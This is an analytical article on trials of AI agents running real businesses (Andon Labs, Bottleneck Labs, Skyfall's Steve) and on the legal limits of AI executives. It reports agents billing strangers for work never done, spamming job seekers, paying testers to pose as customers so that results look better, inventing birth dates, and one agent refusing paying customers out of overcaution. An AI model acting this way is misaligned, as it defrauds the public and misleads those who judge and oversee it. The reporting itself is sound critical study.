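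Andon Labs began testing AI in business to learn when AI systems would be able to acquire money and other resources on their own, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a company post. An AI whose goals differed from its owners' could spend its earnings on its own goals. A shop that loses money is therefore mildly reassuring, although Andon Labs says that both businesses have improved with each better LLM and expects them to become profitable.

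Andon Labs has tried to protect the shop's workers from harm during the experiment. It, not Luna, formally employs them, so their wages are guaranteed and they have the usual legal rights of employees. The company wrote that nobody's income rests solely on what an AI decides, but added, "For now." Petersson worries about what comes next, because companies are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly. He told the magazine Inc. that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

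These protections are right, but they make the trial less like an ordinary job. Employees whose pay is safe can leave Luna's instructions undone or put up price tags it opposed, and some of the shop's better decisions were made this way. The employees might have obeyed if they had feared for their jobs.

There is little evidence so far of harm to workers. The café has an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026). According to the entry's AI-written summary, no direct harm has occurred, but according to the explanation below it, the system has already led to violations of labour rights. Because the two conflict, the entry is weak evidence either way.

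Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in AI-run businesses. Barmann sees the shop mainly as marketing, and on its Y Combinator page, *Andon Labs*, the company describes its goal as building a "Safe Autonomous Organization". In September it opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, so that other people can hand a company to an agent with access to email, a phone and a bank account. Andon Labs wants many more experiments than it could run itself, but accepts that many unattended businesses could cause more accidents, so it wants strong automated monitoring first. It has paid for Luna's and Mona's mistakes itself, whereas owners who use Pion will risk their own money.

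## Short real-money trials of AI agents online

Luna and Mona had to deal with rent, absent staff and spoiled tomatoes, problems a software company can mostly avoid. Three other trials in 2026 came closer to Skyfall's test by giving agents real money and businesses that operate only online. In July, Bottleneck Labs, a company that publishes experiments with AI agents, put one in charge of a phone app for a day and described the trial in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. It tested seven more agents for a second report in September, and Andon Labs ran a larger trial that ended in early December. The agents in the first two trials earned nothing from customers, while those in the third made 12 sales but lost money.

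### A phone app for 24 hours

GPT-5.6 Sol took over GutCheck, an iPhone app in which people with irritable bowel syndrome keep a toilet diary. The app was already on sale in the App Store and had 61 users. The agent, nicknamed Saul, received $350, an email address, full control of a computer and permission to change the app's code. A day later, the agent had $250.50 left, and the app had 66 users and no new revenue.

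The headline gives the loss as $447, of which $99.50 was cash. The other $347.50 is probably the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck Labs also counted model costs as losses in its second trial. Saul's requests to the model contained 320.7 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, so the cost would be about $1.08 per million tokens.

Saul started well. It checked the cash, users and subscriptions, found parts of the app to improve, and reasoned that finding users was a better use of a single day than engineering. But it could not reach many people. Bot checks kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and sign-in errors hindered advertising through Apple and Meta. Its best idea was to ask the founder of a patient support group for permission to promote the app there. The founder said yes, and agreed to post for Saul when the forum's checks blocked it.

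As the deadline approached, Saul paid $99.50 for a campaign in which 50 people would test the app and be encouraged to buy it. If they had bought it, some of the company's own money would have come back as revenue. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports that the testers did not arrive in time, so they cannot explain the five new users. By the end of the trial, the company had received nothing in return for its entire drop in cash.

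Saul also sent many emails to people who had signed up to try early versions of the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, first cutting it to $4.99 a year and finally making the app free. That may have attracted a few users, but it ended any chance of revenue.

褚 reproduces the full instructions, which encouraged this behaviour. According to them, the company would close for good unless revenue and users grew significantly, and neither unspent money nor results after the deadline would count. Some readers compared this to a department that has to use up its budget by the end of the year. Others replied that pressure does not excuse deception, and that Saul could have said the task was impossible. The instructions make the spending and the free app close to rational, but they are a poor excuse for paying people to become customers, because that would have misled whoever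 judged the results.

Faults in the harness took up much of the day. The bank's card tool, which Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested properly, was broken, and Saul spent three hours persuading the testing service by email to accept a bank transfer. The browser then used up the computer's memory and stopped all work for another three hours, an eighth of the trial. Saul's records show no sign that it noticed the interruption. Its persistence in arranging the payment was impressive, but a better harness would have made most of that effort unnecessary.

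### Seven agents start from nothing

In the second trial, seven models each had $300, a computer, a payment account and 72 hours, but no product or customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives their whole instruction as "Make as much money as you can, starting now." These are the combined results:

| Measure | Total for seven agents |
|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $2,100.00 |
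| Cash at the end | $1,740.20 |
| Cost of running the models | about $2,800 |
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Invoices sent to strangers | $12,431 |
| Genuine visitors to their websites | 11 |
| Revenue from other people | $0 |

The only payment the agents received was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Running the models cost nearly eight times as much as everything the agents bought. That was about $400 per agent for three days, or $4,000 a month at the same rate, a fifth of the revenue of the imaginary company with 200 customers.

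Almost all of these agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, so a busier agent would probably have cost more. Muse slept for over 40 hours in a row. In July, the harness had regularly sent Saul a message telling it to continue. These businesses had almost no visitors to wait for, though waiting can be sensible when a business expects replies.

Qwen 3.8, under the name Quinn, made one of the more promising products, a service called CodeProbe that checked publicly available code for problems and offered a more thorough audit for a fee. Quinn sent free reports to the owners of the code, and one of them publicly recommended the service as useful. He did so in exchange for a free audit, so this is weak evidence of demand, but it suggests the work had some value.

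When its email services restricted it, Quinn began sending invoices instead. It sent strangers 50 invoices of between $49 and $599, totaling $12,350, for audits they had not ordered and Quinn had not done. Its recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided that billing these people for the paid version was "a legitimate sales action" because they had already received a free report. Unlike a sales email, an invoice tells people that they owe money, and a busy owner might pay it without checking.

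If one recipient had paid by mistake, Quinn would have earned more from outsiders than the other six agents combined, and anyone judging the trial by revenue alone would have called Quinn the winner.

Grok 4.5 sold a CV-rewriting service called ApplyBoost. It collected about 780 email addresses from discussions on Hacker News, a technology forum, where people had posted that they were looking for work. Some recipients told it to stop. One started a public discussion to ask whether others were also getting its messages, which arrived about three times a day. Grok also sent $81 in unsolicited invoices, for much the same reason as Quinn.

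GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours, and its first 20 messages brought no replies.

Bottleneck Labs stopped Quinn after seeing complaints from the strangers it had contacted, and stopped Grok after learning of the problem. It then voided all the invoices and disabled the email accounts. Models had told similar lies for profit in simulations, where the suppliers were imaginary. A rule like Steve's, requiring an owner's approval, could have held back the invoices and mass emails, but only if someone had foreseen the need for it.

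### Fifteen businesses under stricter rules

Andon Labs wrote some of those rules in advance for Make Me a Million-Bench. Three newer models each started five businesses on the company's Pion platform, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the models could not contact strangers to sell to them. They also had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November.

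| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $256 |

The losses match those that Andon Labs lists for the individual businesses, and add up to $2,742 before the cost of running the models.

Astra ranked first by profit because it spent the least. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. It had concluded that the most profitable strategy was to do nothing. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thinks it based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

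Most of Fable's revenue came from reports that builders need for energy permits ($316) and printed programmes for funerals ($338). All of its sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on one bought something. Faisal says about 4% is typical for businesses run by people.

Fable's revenue and losses imply that its five businesses spent about $1,711. If 4% of those clicks had led to purchases of the same average size, revenue would have been roughly $1,640, nearly enough to break even. This estimate excludes the cost of fulfilling the extra orders and running the model, and 4%, a typical rate for all kinds of business, may be too high for new, unknown ones. Still, the gap is much smaller than in September, which supports Andon Labs' view that the best models are getting close to running a profitable business.

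The ban on contacting strangers dealt with the worst behaviour of the September trial, but agents still made false statements. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to give a false one. Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have.

How much people helped is less clear. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra asked for it 21 times and that Neon completed tasks that the other models handed to a person. People may therefore have done some of the setup, but nothing suggests that they found the customers.

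### Plenty of products and few customers

A longer competition had a similar start, even though a human operator was responsible for promoting the agents' products and finding customers. Vermeulen's *I Gave 7 AI Agents $100 Each to Build Startups* describes a 12-week race in which each agent chose an idea, wrote all the code and put a website online.

*AI Startup Race Week 1* reports that the agents produced 764 web pages and 591 blog posts, 412 of them by Gemini, but attracted only 12 real users, all for one agent's product. Gemini also spent 28 sessions writing its requests for help in the wrong file. According to *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results*, all seven products could take payments by the end of the second week, but none had a customer. These figures come from the organiser and cover only the first two weeks of a 12-week race. They are consistent with the other trials, in which agents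 could build something to sell within hours but had trouble getting anyone to look at it.

### Limits that an acquired business removes

The September result is very weak evidence of whether the agents' products were good. Even if 4% of visitors normally bought, 11 visitors would produce no sales about 64% of the time. The emails are somewhat stronger evidence, since 2,797 of them led to no purchases, but most people ignore unexpected offers from unknown senders.

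One run per model is also not enough to rank them. In Andon Labs' trial, Fable's five businesses lost between $95 and $503, and Astra's lost between $18 and $254. With one business each, either model could have lost less.

Critics quoted by 褚 add that a human founder would struggle to raise revenue reliably in 24 hours, and one called the July trial an advertisement. Bottleneck Labs benefits from the attention a shocking result brings, and its September post asks readers partway through to subscribe. But it also published the agents' full records, so others can check its account of the invoices and emails. The misconduct is therefore better established than any general conclusion about whether agents can make money.

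An acquired business with paying customers removes the largest of these limits. Its agent does not have to find a first buyer, and it may inherit advertising and email accounts that other companies already trust. Six months is also long enough to see whether new customers stay. GutCheck had only part of this advantage. It came with a finished product, but it had few users and only one day to find more.

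Buying a company does not solve the other problems. Each trial still runs only once, and Skyfall, like Bottleneck Labs, reports its own results. The instruction to double revenue in six months is less crude than one to make as much money as possible, but an agent could still meet it by billing people who had not agreed to pay.

An agent also has more to lose when a business already has customers. A subscription company that emailed its customers three times a day, as ApplyBoost did to job seekers, could drive away people who would have kept paying every month. Astra's strategy of doing nothing would not work either. With monthly churn of 5% and no new customers, a company with 200 customers would have about 147 after six months.

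## Results from the three businesses Skyfall bought

At least two of the businesses that Skyfall's AI now runs had revenue before the AI took over, whereas almost none of the agents in the short trials had any. Skyfall published its first results for these businesses on 9 November 2026, the day it launched Steve. It identifies the businesses only by number.

| Business | Time on Steve by 9 November | Reported result |
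|---|---|---|
| Business One | Over two months | Monthly revenue up 127.7% |
| Business Two | Over two months | Revenue steady, about 3% below its level at purchase |
| Business Three | One week | Too early to report |

The exact percentages come from Stanciuc, who received the results from Skyfall before the launch. In its announcement, Skyfall AI rounds Business One's growth to "2.3x over the last quarter" (a 127.7% rise multiplies revenue by 2.277). It describes Business Two's revenue as "stabilized" and leaves out the 3% shortfall.

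When Skyfall bought Business Two, its revenue had been falling steadily for five years, churn was high, and for a time it had gained no new paying users. Skyfall says the business is now bringing in new customers. This could be the most impressive of the results, because agents in the short trials mostly failed to do it, but the announcement doesn't give the number of new customers or explain how Steve found them.

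If Skyfall measured Business One's growth from the day of purchase, the business has already passed the July goal of doubling revenue. Business Two's revenue is 3% below its level at purchase, so to reach the goal it would have to multiply its revenue by 2.06, or grow by about 20% a month for four months.

The two percentages are also hard to combine without knowing the size of each business. Suppose, hypothetically, that Business One earned $1,000 a month at the start and Business Two earned $10,000. Their combined revenue would have risen from $11,000 to $11,977, or 9%. If the starting revenues were reversed, it would have risen to $23,740, or 116%.

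### Which months the growth covers

Skyfall reports Business One's growth over a quarter, but it had run the business on Steve for "over two months". That phrase usually means less than three months, so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

An innocent explanation is that companies usually total their revenue by calendar month, so on 9 November the obvious comparison was between October and July. Skyfall was still looking for a company to buy in late July, so the business would have been under its previous owner for most or all of that month, making it a reasonable baseline. But "the last quarter" could also mean July to September, in which case Steve would have been in charge for only about three to seven weeks of it.

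The length of the period also changes the monthly rate:

monthly growth = (final revenue / starting revenue)^(1 / number of months) − 1

Business One's revenue grew 31.6% a month if the growth took place over three months, or 50.9% a month if it took place over two. Both rates are far above the 12.2% a month that Skyfall's goal requires. If revenue grew at the same rate each month for three months and Steve took over after the first, it grew 73% under Steve. That is still very fast, but the mismatch between the two periods could considerably reduce Steve's share of the growth. Skyfall could settle the question with a chart of monthly revenue that marks the purchase and the day Steve took over.

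### The deadlock and the email tests

The announcement describes two occasions when Steve changed its own harness. One followed a routine website update, in which a growth agent asked an engineering agent to put the new version online. The engineering agent handed the job straight back. The two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility, and one of them lacked the access needed to do it. Steve eventually changed its rules so that the orchestrator decides what to do when agents disagree.

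This is a sensible fix for a fairly basic fault. An ordinary program could count the handovers and raise an alarm after the third. The website also gets updated only if the agent the orchestrator chooses has the necessary access, and Skyfall does not say whether a person had to grant it. It also doesn't say how long the loop lasted or who noticed it first. A website update can usually wait a day, but the same loop over a broken payment page would cost the business money every hour.

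The other occasion involved lifecycle emails, the automatic messages customers receive when, for example, they sign up or their free trial is about to end. Steve tested several approaches and wrote the best-performing versions into its instructions for later emails.

Marketing teams routinely compare emails this way, but a very small company has few customers to test on. Suppose Steve sends five equally good emails to 100 people each, and each person has a 5% chance of responding. Each email would get five responses on average, but the most successful of the five would average about 7.6 through luck alone. Steve would then record an improvement of roughly 50% even though the emails were equally good. Testing the apparent winner again on new recipients would catch most such mistakes. The announcement gives neither the number of recipients nor the size of the improvement, so readers can't tell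 whether Steve learned anything useful from the emails.

In July, Skyfall AI said that the test would identify "critical failure scenarios along the way", but the November announcement describes only one operating failure, the deadlock. A new system running two businesses for more than two months has very probably had others, and a fuller list would be more informative than another success.

### What "autonomous" now means

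In July, the founders hoped to prove that AI could do all of a company's operational work with, in BetaKit's words, "few, or maybe even no, humans required". NextView Ventures described a company with "virtually no human hands on the wheel". By November, a human owner was setting the direction, controlling Steve's goals and permissions, and approving the most important decisions.

In its November announcement, Skyfall also still uses the stronger language, describing the three businesses as running "autonomously" and inviting founders to apply if they want their products to run "100% autonomously". Given the owner's role, "autonomous" can now only mean that Steve does the daily work by itself, within limits that a person sets and can change. Many owners have a similar arrangement with a hired manager.

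The November version is more responsible than the July plan, and it may be closer to what the founders always expected. UNLEASH (2026) quotes Suleman, the chief technology officer, as saying that people "should always remain responsible in some capacity". But the November version also makes the revenue figures harder to interpret, because Skyfall owns these businesses and the human owner is presumably someone at Skyfall, perhaps one of its experienced founders.

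Counting decisions would not show how much the owner contributed. If Steve faces 1,000 decisions a week and refers five to the owner, it decides 99.5% of them alone. But the owner may still be responsible for most of the growth if those five include the price, the advertising budget and the type of customer to pursue.

People also work on Steve, although the July terms limited them to the initial set-up. If Skyfall's staff kept repairing the harness in September and October, they were helping to run the businesses even if they never answered a customer. They probably did keep working on Steve in the weeks before its public launch.

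### Missing figures and public dashboards

The announcement leaves out most of the information that a buyer or lender would ask for about a business:

- when Skyfall bought each business, and for how much;
- each business's revenue at purchase and in the months before;
- the number of customers, and current churn;
- profit, and spending on advertising and AI models;
- any changes in price;
- how often people approved, refused or corrected Steve's decisions.

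There are good reasons to keep the names secret. Customers who know that an AI is in charge may behave differently, as they did when Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius for fun. Curious visitors can also raise sales for a while, which probably happened at the café in Stockholm. Anonymity avoids both problems, but it also prevents outsiders from looking up the businesses' prices, reading their reviews or asking their customers whether the service has got worse.

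Skyfall planned to launch a public dashboard for each business, under an anonymous name, alongside the announcement. The dashboards were to show goals, metrics, decisions, scheduled jobs, the agents' work and changes to the harness. A full record of decisions could answer many of the questions about the owner's role. Skyfall's description does not mention costs or human approvals, though either could appear among the metrics and decisions.

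A dashboard that Skyfall fills in is Skyfall's own account, but independent checks are possible without naming a business. For example, TrustMRR's public *Stealth Company* listing gives an unnamed online business's revenue, verified through its payment provider. Skyfall could publish its revenue the same way at very little cost.

### The plan to buy five more start-ups

On the same day, Skyfall announced a $2 million programme to buy five early-stage start-ups and run them on Steve. Steve is currently meant for digital businesses, such as SaaS products and apps for the online-shop platform Shopify, but Skyfall plans to extend it to more types of business.

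Testing more businesses would be more informative, but early-stage start-ups are a poor choice for measuring growth. They have so little revenue that a few sales can double it, and their histories are too short to show reliably how they would have done under their founders. An older company with 200 customers and three years of steady records would be much better evidence, even if its growth looked less dramatic.

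### How fast small software companies normally grow

Revenue at a typical software company grows far more slowly than Skyfall's goal requires. SaaS Capital's *2026 Private B2B SaaS Company Growth Rate Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 private companies by a lender to the industry, found median growth of 22% in 2025, and 20% among companies without outside investors. Only 7.3% of the surveyed companies failed to grow, so Business Two, with five years of decline, is unusually weak. SaaS Capital's *2025 B2B Benchmarking Private SaaS Company Growth Rates* (2025) found that median growth fell from 30% in 2023 to 25% in 2024.

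A few companies do much better, though still far worse than Business One. SaaS Capital's *Benchmarking Metrics for Bootstrapped SaaS Companies* puts the median at 15% and the 90th percentile at 42.3% for companies with no outside investors and annual revenue of $3 million to $20 million.

Smaller companies tend to grow faster. SaaStr's *The B2B Reality Check* puts growth of 25% below the median for a company with $2 million in annual revenue but above it for one with $20 million. Skyfall's businesses are probably smaller than either, since a company priced at Skyfall's original limit would typically have annual revenue of about $250,000. For companies with annual revenue below $1 million, Mowt's *The state of SaaS metrics in 2026* (2026) gives median growth of 75% a year. This figure is only a rough guide, because Mowt combined several surveys and left out the fastest-growing AI companies.

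The next table converts these rates to the same periods, assuming steady growth.

| Company or goal | Growth in a year | Growth in three months | Growth in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median private company (SaaS Capital) | 22% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| 90th percentile, $3 million to $20 million in revenue, no outside investors (SaaS Capital) | 42.3% | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| Median company under $1 million (Mowt) | 75% | 15.0% | 4.8% |
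| Skyfall's goal | 300% | 41.4% | 12.2% |
| Business One | – | 127.7% | 31.6% |

At this pace, Business One's revenue would be about 27 times as high after a year, and almost no company keeps that up. ChartMogul's *The Slow Decay of Growth (and how to avoid it)* followed more than 700 software companies that had grown by at least 20% in 2024. Their median growth fell from 65% that year to 28% the next. Part of this fall comes from how ChartMogul chose the companies, since a group picked for one good year usually does worse the next. The same applies to Business One, which stands out as the better of two results.

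Business One's quarter is therefore far from typical. It is much less clear how rare such a quarter is among businesses of its size, because the surveys report growth over a year and mostly cover larger companies. Growth can vary far more in a single quarter at a tiny company.

### Ways to double revenue without good management

UNLEASH says there is "a decent chance the experiment works" but argues that success would show only that running a small software business is mostly administration. Doubled revenue may not show even that, because a badly managed company can also double its revenue. The examples below use invented figures and are not claims about what Steve did.

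The simplest explanation for Business One's growth is a tiny starting base. A business earning $1,000 a month could match that growth with one new customer paying $1,277. A business earning $10,000 a month from 100 customers would need 128 more at the same price, which it could hardly gain by accident. ChartMogul's *Benchmark your SaaS growth* reports that 53% of software and AI companies reach $10,000 a month with roughly that mix of customers and prices.

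Chance matters most when a business depends on a few one-off sales. If an app averages four sales a month and demand never changes, any given month still has about a one-in-five chance of having at least twice as many sales as an earlier one. For an app that averages 40 sales a month, the chance is well under 1%. Subscriptions make revenue steadier still, because most customers pay again the next month.

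Paid advertising can produce fast growth and still lose money. Suppose the imaginary company with 200 customers paying $100 a month gains 256 more through advertising that costs $1,500 per new customer. Ignoring anyone who leaves in the meantime, its monthly revenue rises by 128%. But if 10% of the new customers leave each month, they will each pay only about $1,000 in total on average, so the company will have spent $384,000 to bring in about $256,000.

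A price rise can work even faster. If the company charges $250 instead of $100 and only 18 customers leave at once, revenue rises by 127.5%. But if the remaining customers then look for alternatives and 15% of them leave each month, revenue without new customers will be below its original level by the sixth month, after the good quarterly result has been published. Customers who pay more may leave sooner. In ChartMogul's data, 74% of customers in the cheapest quarter of sign-ups remained after a year, compared with 45% in the most expensive quarter. But those customers had bought different products and plans, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one company raises its price.

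Skyfall reports "total monthly revenue", which may differ from the monthly recurring revenue that software companies often track. Recurring revenue spreads a yearly payment over 12 months. If total revenue means all the money received in a month, annual plans can inflate it. Suppose a company has 200 customers who each pay $100 a month, and 28 of them switch to a plan that costs $1,000 a year, paid in advance. The company receives $45,200 that month instead of $20,000, a rise of 126%, even though it has no new customers and its recurring revenue has fallen slightly. ChartMogul found that both low-priced and high-priced software companies get about half their revenue from annual plans.

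Some of these changes could also be good decisions. An owner who has charged too little for years should raise the price, and ChartMogul found in its research that changes to pricing and packaging led to more gains in turning users into paying customers than any other change. To tell a good decision from a lucky or harmful one, outsiders would need to know what Steve changed, what it cost and whether the customers stayed.

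### Recovery from a bad month

A business can also grow quickly just by returning to its normal revenue. In July 2026, the unnamed business on TrustMRR had earned $536 in the previous 30 days, down 55.2%, which implies about $1,196 in the 30 days before that. If someone had bought it that day and revenue had gone back to $1,196, the new owner could have reported growth of 123%, almost as much as Business One's.

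Owners who have lost interest in a product are more likely to sell it, and they may have stopped answering emails or fixing faults well before the sale. A buyer who does this work can expect some recovery. Steve would deserve credit for doing it, but finding growth in a well-maintained company would be harder.

Skyfall's people also chose which businesses to buy. A shrewd buyer looks for a product that customers like but that is priced too low or sold on a website that is hard to find. If Skyfall chose Business One for such reasons, part of its growth came from human judgement exercised before Steve made any decisions.

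### What would have happened without Steve

Every explanation so far comes back to the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the business without the AI. If that were known, Steve's contribution would be easy to calculate:

Steve's effect = revenue with Steve / revenue without Steve

If Business One was already growing by 20% a month, three more months at that rate would have multiplied its revenue by 1.73 without Steve. Steve would then have raised revenue by a further factor of 2.277 / 1.728, or about 1.32. Steve would account for the whole 127.7% increase if revenue had been flat, but might account for almost none of it if the business was only recovering from a bad month. An estimate based on earlier growth could also understate Steve's effect, because rapid growth normally slows.

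Compared with a continued decline, Business Two's result looks weaker than Skyfall's description suggests. A company whose revenue halves over five years loses about 1.15% a month, or 2.3% after two months and 3.4% after three. Business Two's revenue is 3% below its level at purchase, so if it was already shrinking at about this rate, it would have fallen about as far without Steve.

The result would be better if the earlier decline had been steeper. If revenue had fallen by 80% over the five years, another three months at the same rate would have reduced it by 7.7%, so a fall of only 3% would be a real improvement. The timing of the fall also matters. The word "stabilized" would be justified if revenue dropped in the first two weeks and then levelled off, but not if it fell steadily to the same figure.

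A change of owner can affect revenue whoever takes over. Some customers leave when a founder they trusted goes, while a new owner may bring money for overdue repairs. A fair comparison for Steve is therefore the same business under a competent new human owner with the same budget, which is a harder standard than the business's performance before the sale.

### What a convincing six-month report would contain

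Skyfall bought Business One and Business Two after its July announcement and had both on Steve by about 9 September, so their six-month mark should fall between late January and early March 2027. Business Three joined around 2 November. If Skyfall bought it shortly before then, its six months will end in late April or early May.

Skyfall should publish the baseline before those dates. Average monthly recurring revenue over the six or twelve months before purchase would be a good choice, because one bad month would barely change it. Skyfall can no longer set the baseline before buying the first three businesses, but it can still do so for the five start-ups. It should also say whether revenue must still be doubled at the end of the six months or only has to reach that level at some point.

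The report should give profit after all costs, including the cost of running the AI, which caused most of the losses in Bottleneck Labs' September trial. The invented accounts below show how a profitable small business could start losing money even as its revenue rose by 127.7%.

| Monthly amount | At purchase | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,000 | $11,385 |
| Servers and payment fees | $500 | $900 |
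| Advertising | $0 | $3,500 |
| Running the AI | $0 | $6,500 |
| People's time | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| Profit or loss | $2,000 profit | $1,015 loss |

The $6,500 is about what Luna cost per month at Andon Market. A software company may need much less from its AI, and its revenue could soon exceed what the AI costs. But whether this business succeeds depends on its advertising and AI costs, which the revenue figure doesn't include.

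A log of human involvement would show who did what. It should include the owner's approvals and refusals, any instructions about strategy, the hours Skyfall's engineers spent on Steve, and any changes of LLM. The dashboards could show all this without identifying the businesses. A log is especially important for price changes and advertising budgets, since one human decision on either could account for most of a quarter's growth.

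Comparison businesses would give the best evidence on the counterfactual. Rocketable, the other start-up that buys software products to automate them, is a natural candidate. According to Y Combinator's *Rocketable*, the company believes today's models are intelligent enough for most of the tasks, whereas Skyfall thinks they need a world model. But the two companies own different products and may choose them differently, so a gap in their results could have many causes.

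It would be fairer to assign the businesses by lot. Skyfall could buy its five start-ups, randomly give three to Steve and two to experienced human managers, and provide the same budget for each. All three of Steve's businesses would still grow faster than both of the others by luck one time in ten. With eight businesses divided equally, the chance that all four of Steve's would come out ahead by luck is one in 70. Skyfall could also run a cheaper test inside each business by leaving a random tenth of customers on the old emails. This would measure the effect of Steve's emails, but not of its management as a whole.

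Finally, the results have to include every business Skyfall buys, even any it sells or closes. If luck alone gave a small business a 5% chance of doubling its revenue in six months, the chance that at least one would double is 14% among three businesses and 34% among eight. One success out of eight would therefore prove very little, while five or six would be extremely hard to explain by luck. So far, Skyfall has reported on all three of its purchases, including the one that has not grown.

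## Leadership, legal responsibility and jobs

Even if complete accounts showed that Skyfall's businesses grew and made a profit under Steve, they could not show whether an AI can lead people, who is legally responsible when an AI misleads a customer, or what happened to anyone who worked at the businesses before.

### Whether running a tiny company involves leadership

UNLEASH accepts that an AI can make decisions, but argues that a chief executive is valuable mainly for getting other people to understand decisions and act on them. Sam Pasupalak counts team coordination and budget meetings among the operational work that fills more than half his week, while UNLEASH calls the same meetings leadership. Even if an AI calculated the best budget in advance, the company would still need a meeting where four departments learn whose plan was approved, and somebody to keep the losing departments working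 towards the common goal.

This work grows with the number of people a decision has to pass through. If each layer of managers accurately passes on 80% of what it is told, about half of the original decision is left after three layers (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). A company with an owner and two contractors has no such layers, so UNLEASH compares Skyfall's experiment to testing a bridge design on a stream.

UNLEASH also doubts that a world model could detect the problem. Revenue, churn and support tickets result from what people in a company do, but they don't show what those people believe or which procedures they ignore. Steve's model has the same gap if it relies on such records. If staff stopped following a refund policy because nobody had explained it, the model would register a rise in refunds and might attribute it to the product.

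The objection is right about Skyfall's test, but leadership matters in smaller companies than it assumes. Andon Labs' shop and café have only a few workers each, and their AI managers still failed at this part of the job. Mona accepted a booking for 150 people without telling the staff. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it and let one worker arrive late for months. Skyfall could learn something about leadership from a very small company if it kept the employees.

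The founders accept part of the argument. Pasupalak told BetaKit that even world models cannot replicate some human skills, such as managing the relationships a business depends on. Skyfall was more ambitious in its July announcement, saying that its system would have to understand, among other things, how staffing changes affect productivity. The founders also see the small purchases as a first step towards companies worth tens of millions of dollars, where the objection would apply fully.

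Skyfall may not intend to lead the people in the larger companies it plans to buy later. Pasupalak said it would offer them departure packages, as it does at its first acquisition. If software agents do nearly all the work, an AI chief executive has far fewer people to persuade. Steve ended a deadlock between two of its agents by changing a rule, but a rule change would rarely settle a quarrel between two departments of people.

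Replacing the staff would avoid much of the problem UNLEASH describes, but it has drawbacks. A company's important customers, suppliers and regulators are still people. Much of what employees know about a company is also unwritten, so the company loses that knowledge when they leave. A support worker may know that one large customer always pays late but has never failed to pay, and an AI with only the payment records might cut off that customer's account.

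A good result from Skyfall's test would support the claim that an AI can make the operating decisions of a very small software company, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could do so at a company of 200 people. A bad result would provide equally little evidence about leadership, because a product can fail to attract customers no matter how well its manager handles staff.

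### Tang Yu and Mika

Skyfall calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO", but at least two companies gave an AI that title in 2022. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, made a virtual executive named Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. Dictador, a spirits company, appointed a humanoid robot named Mika its experimental chief executive.

Tang Yu and Mika did much narrower work than their title suggests. NetDragon described Tang Yu as a data hub and analytical tool that would support daily decisions and help manage risk. Mika helped Dictador look for clients and choose artists to design its bottles. Human executives still made the major decisions at both companies, according to PYMNTS, which cites Forbes.

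Steve does much more than either of them if it really handles a company's pricing, marketing and support from day to day. But Skyfall AI also leaves "business-critical decisions" to a human owner, so the difference is how much routine work the AI does. The claim that Steve is first depends on treating that work as a chief executive's job, which UNLEASH disputes.

### Whether an AI can be a director or an officer

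An AI cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many American companies, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Section 141 of that law requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being. Canada's federal corporation law also bars anyone who is not an individual from serving as a director.

The law is less explicit about officers, such as a chief executive. Section 142 lets a corporation choose its officers' titles and duties in its bylaws or by a decision of the board. It does not repeat the words "natural person", but it assumes that officers can sign documents and that a "person" holds each office. Software is not a legal person, so calling it the chief executive gives it no legal duties and no property from which to pay damages. The board can let it do the work, but the directors remain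 responsible for overseeing the company.

Many small software businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), which do not need a board. Delaware's LLC law lets owners arrange management largely as they like, but a manager must be a "person", a term that covers human beings and entities such as corporations and trusts. Skyfall could therefore manage an LLC it owned, and use Steve to do so, but Steve could not be the manager.

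Some legislators want to state the rule more plainly. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in the 2025–26 session, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and bar them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. A Missouri bill introduced in 2025, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has similar terms. Such a law would void an official appointment of Steve. It would probably not stop the arrangement Skyfall described in November, because a human owner could hold the formal positions and leave the daily work to the software.

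### When an AI manager misleads a customer

A company is generally responsible for what its AI tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, a passenger who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow applications after the trip.

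Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the information the chatbot gave. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

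The ruling does not bind other courts, and a company might win a different case by proving it had taken proper care. But the reasoning applies easily to a subscription business. If Steve told a customer that a plan included a feature it lacked, blaming the AI would be a poor defence.

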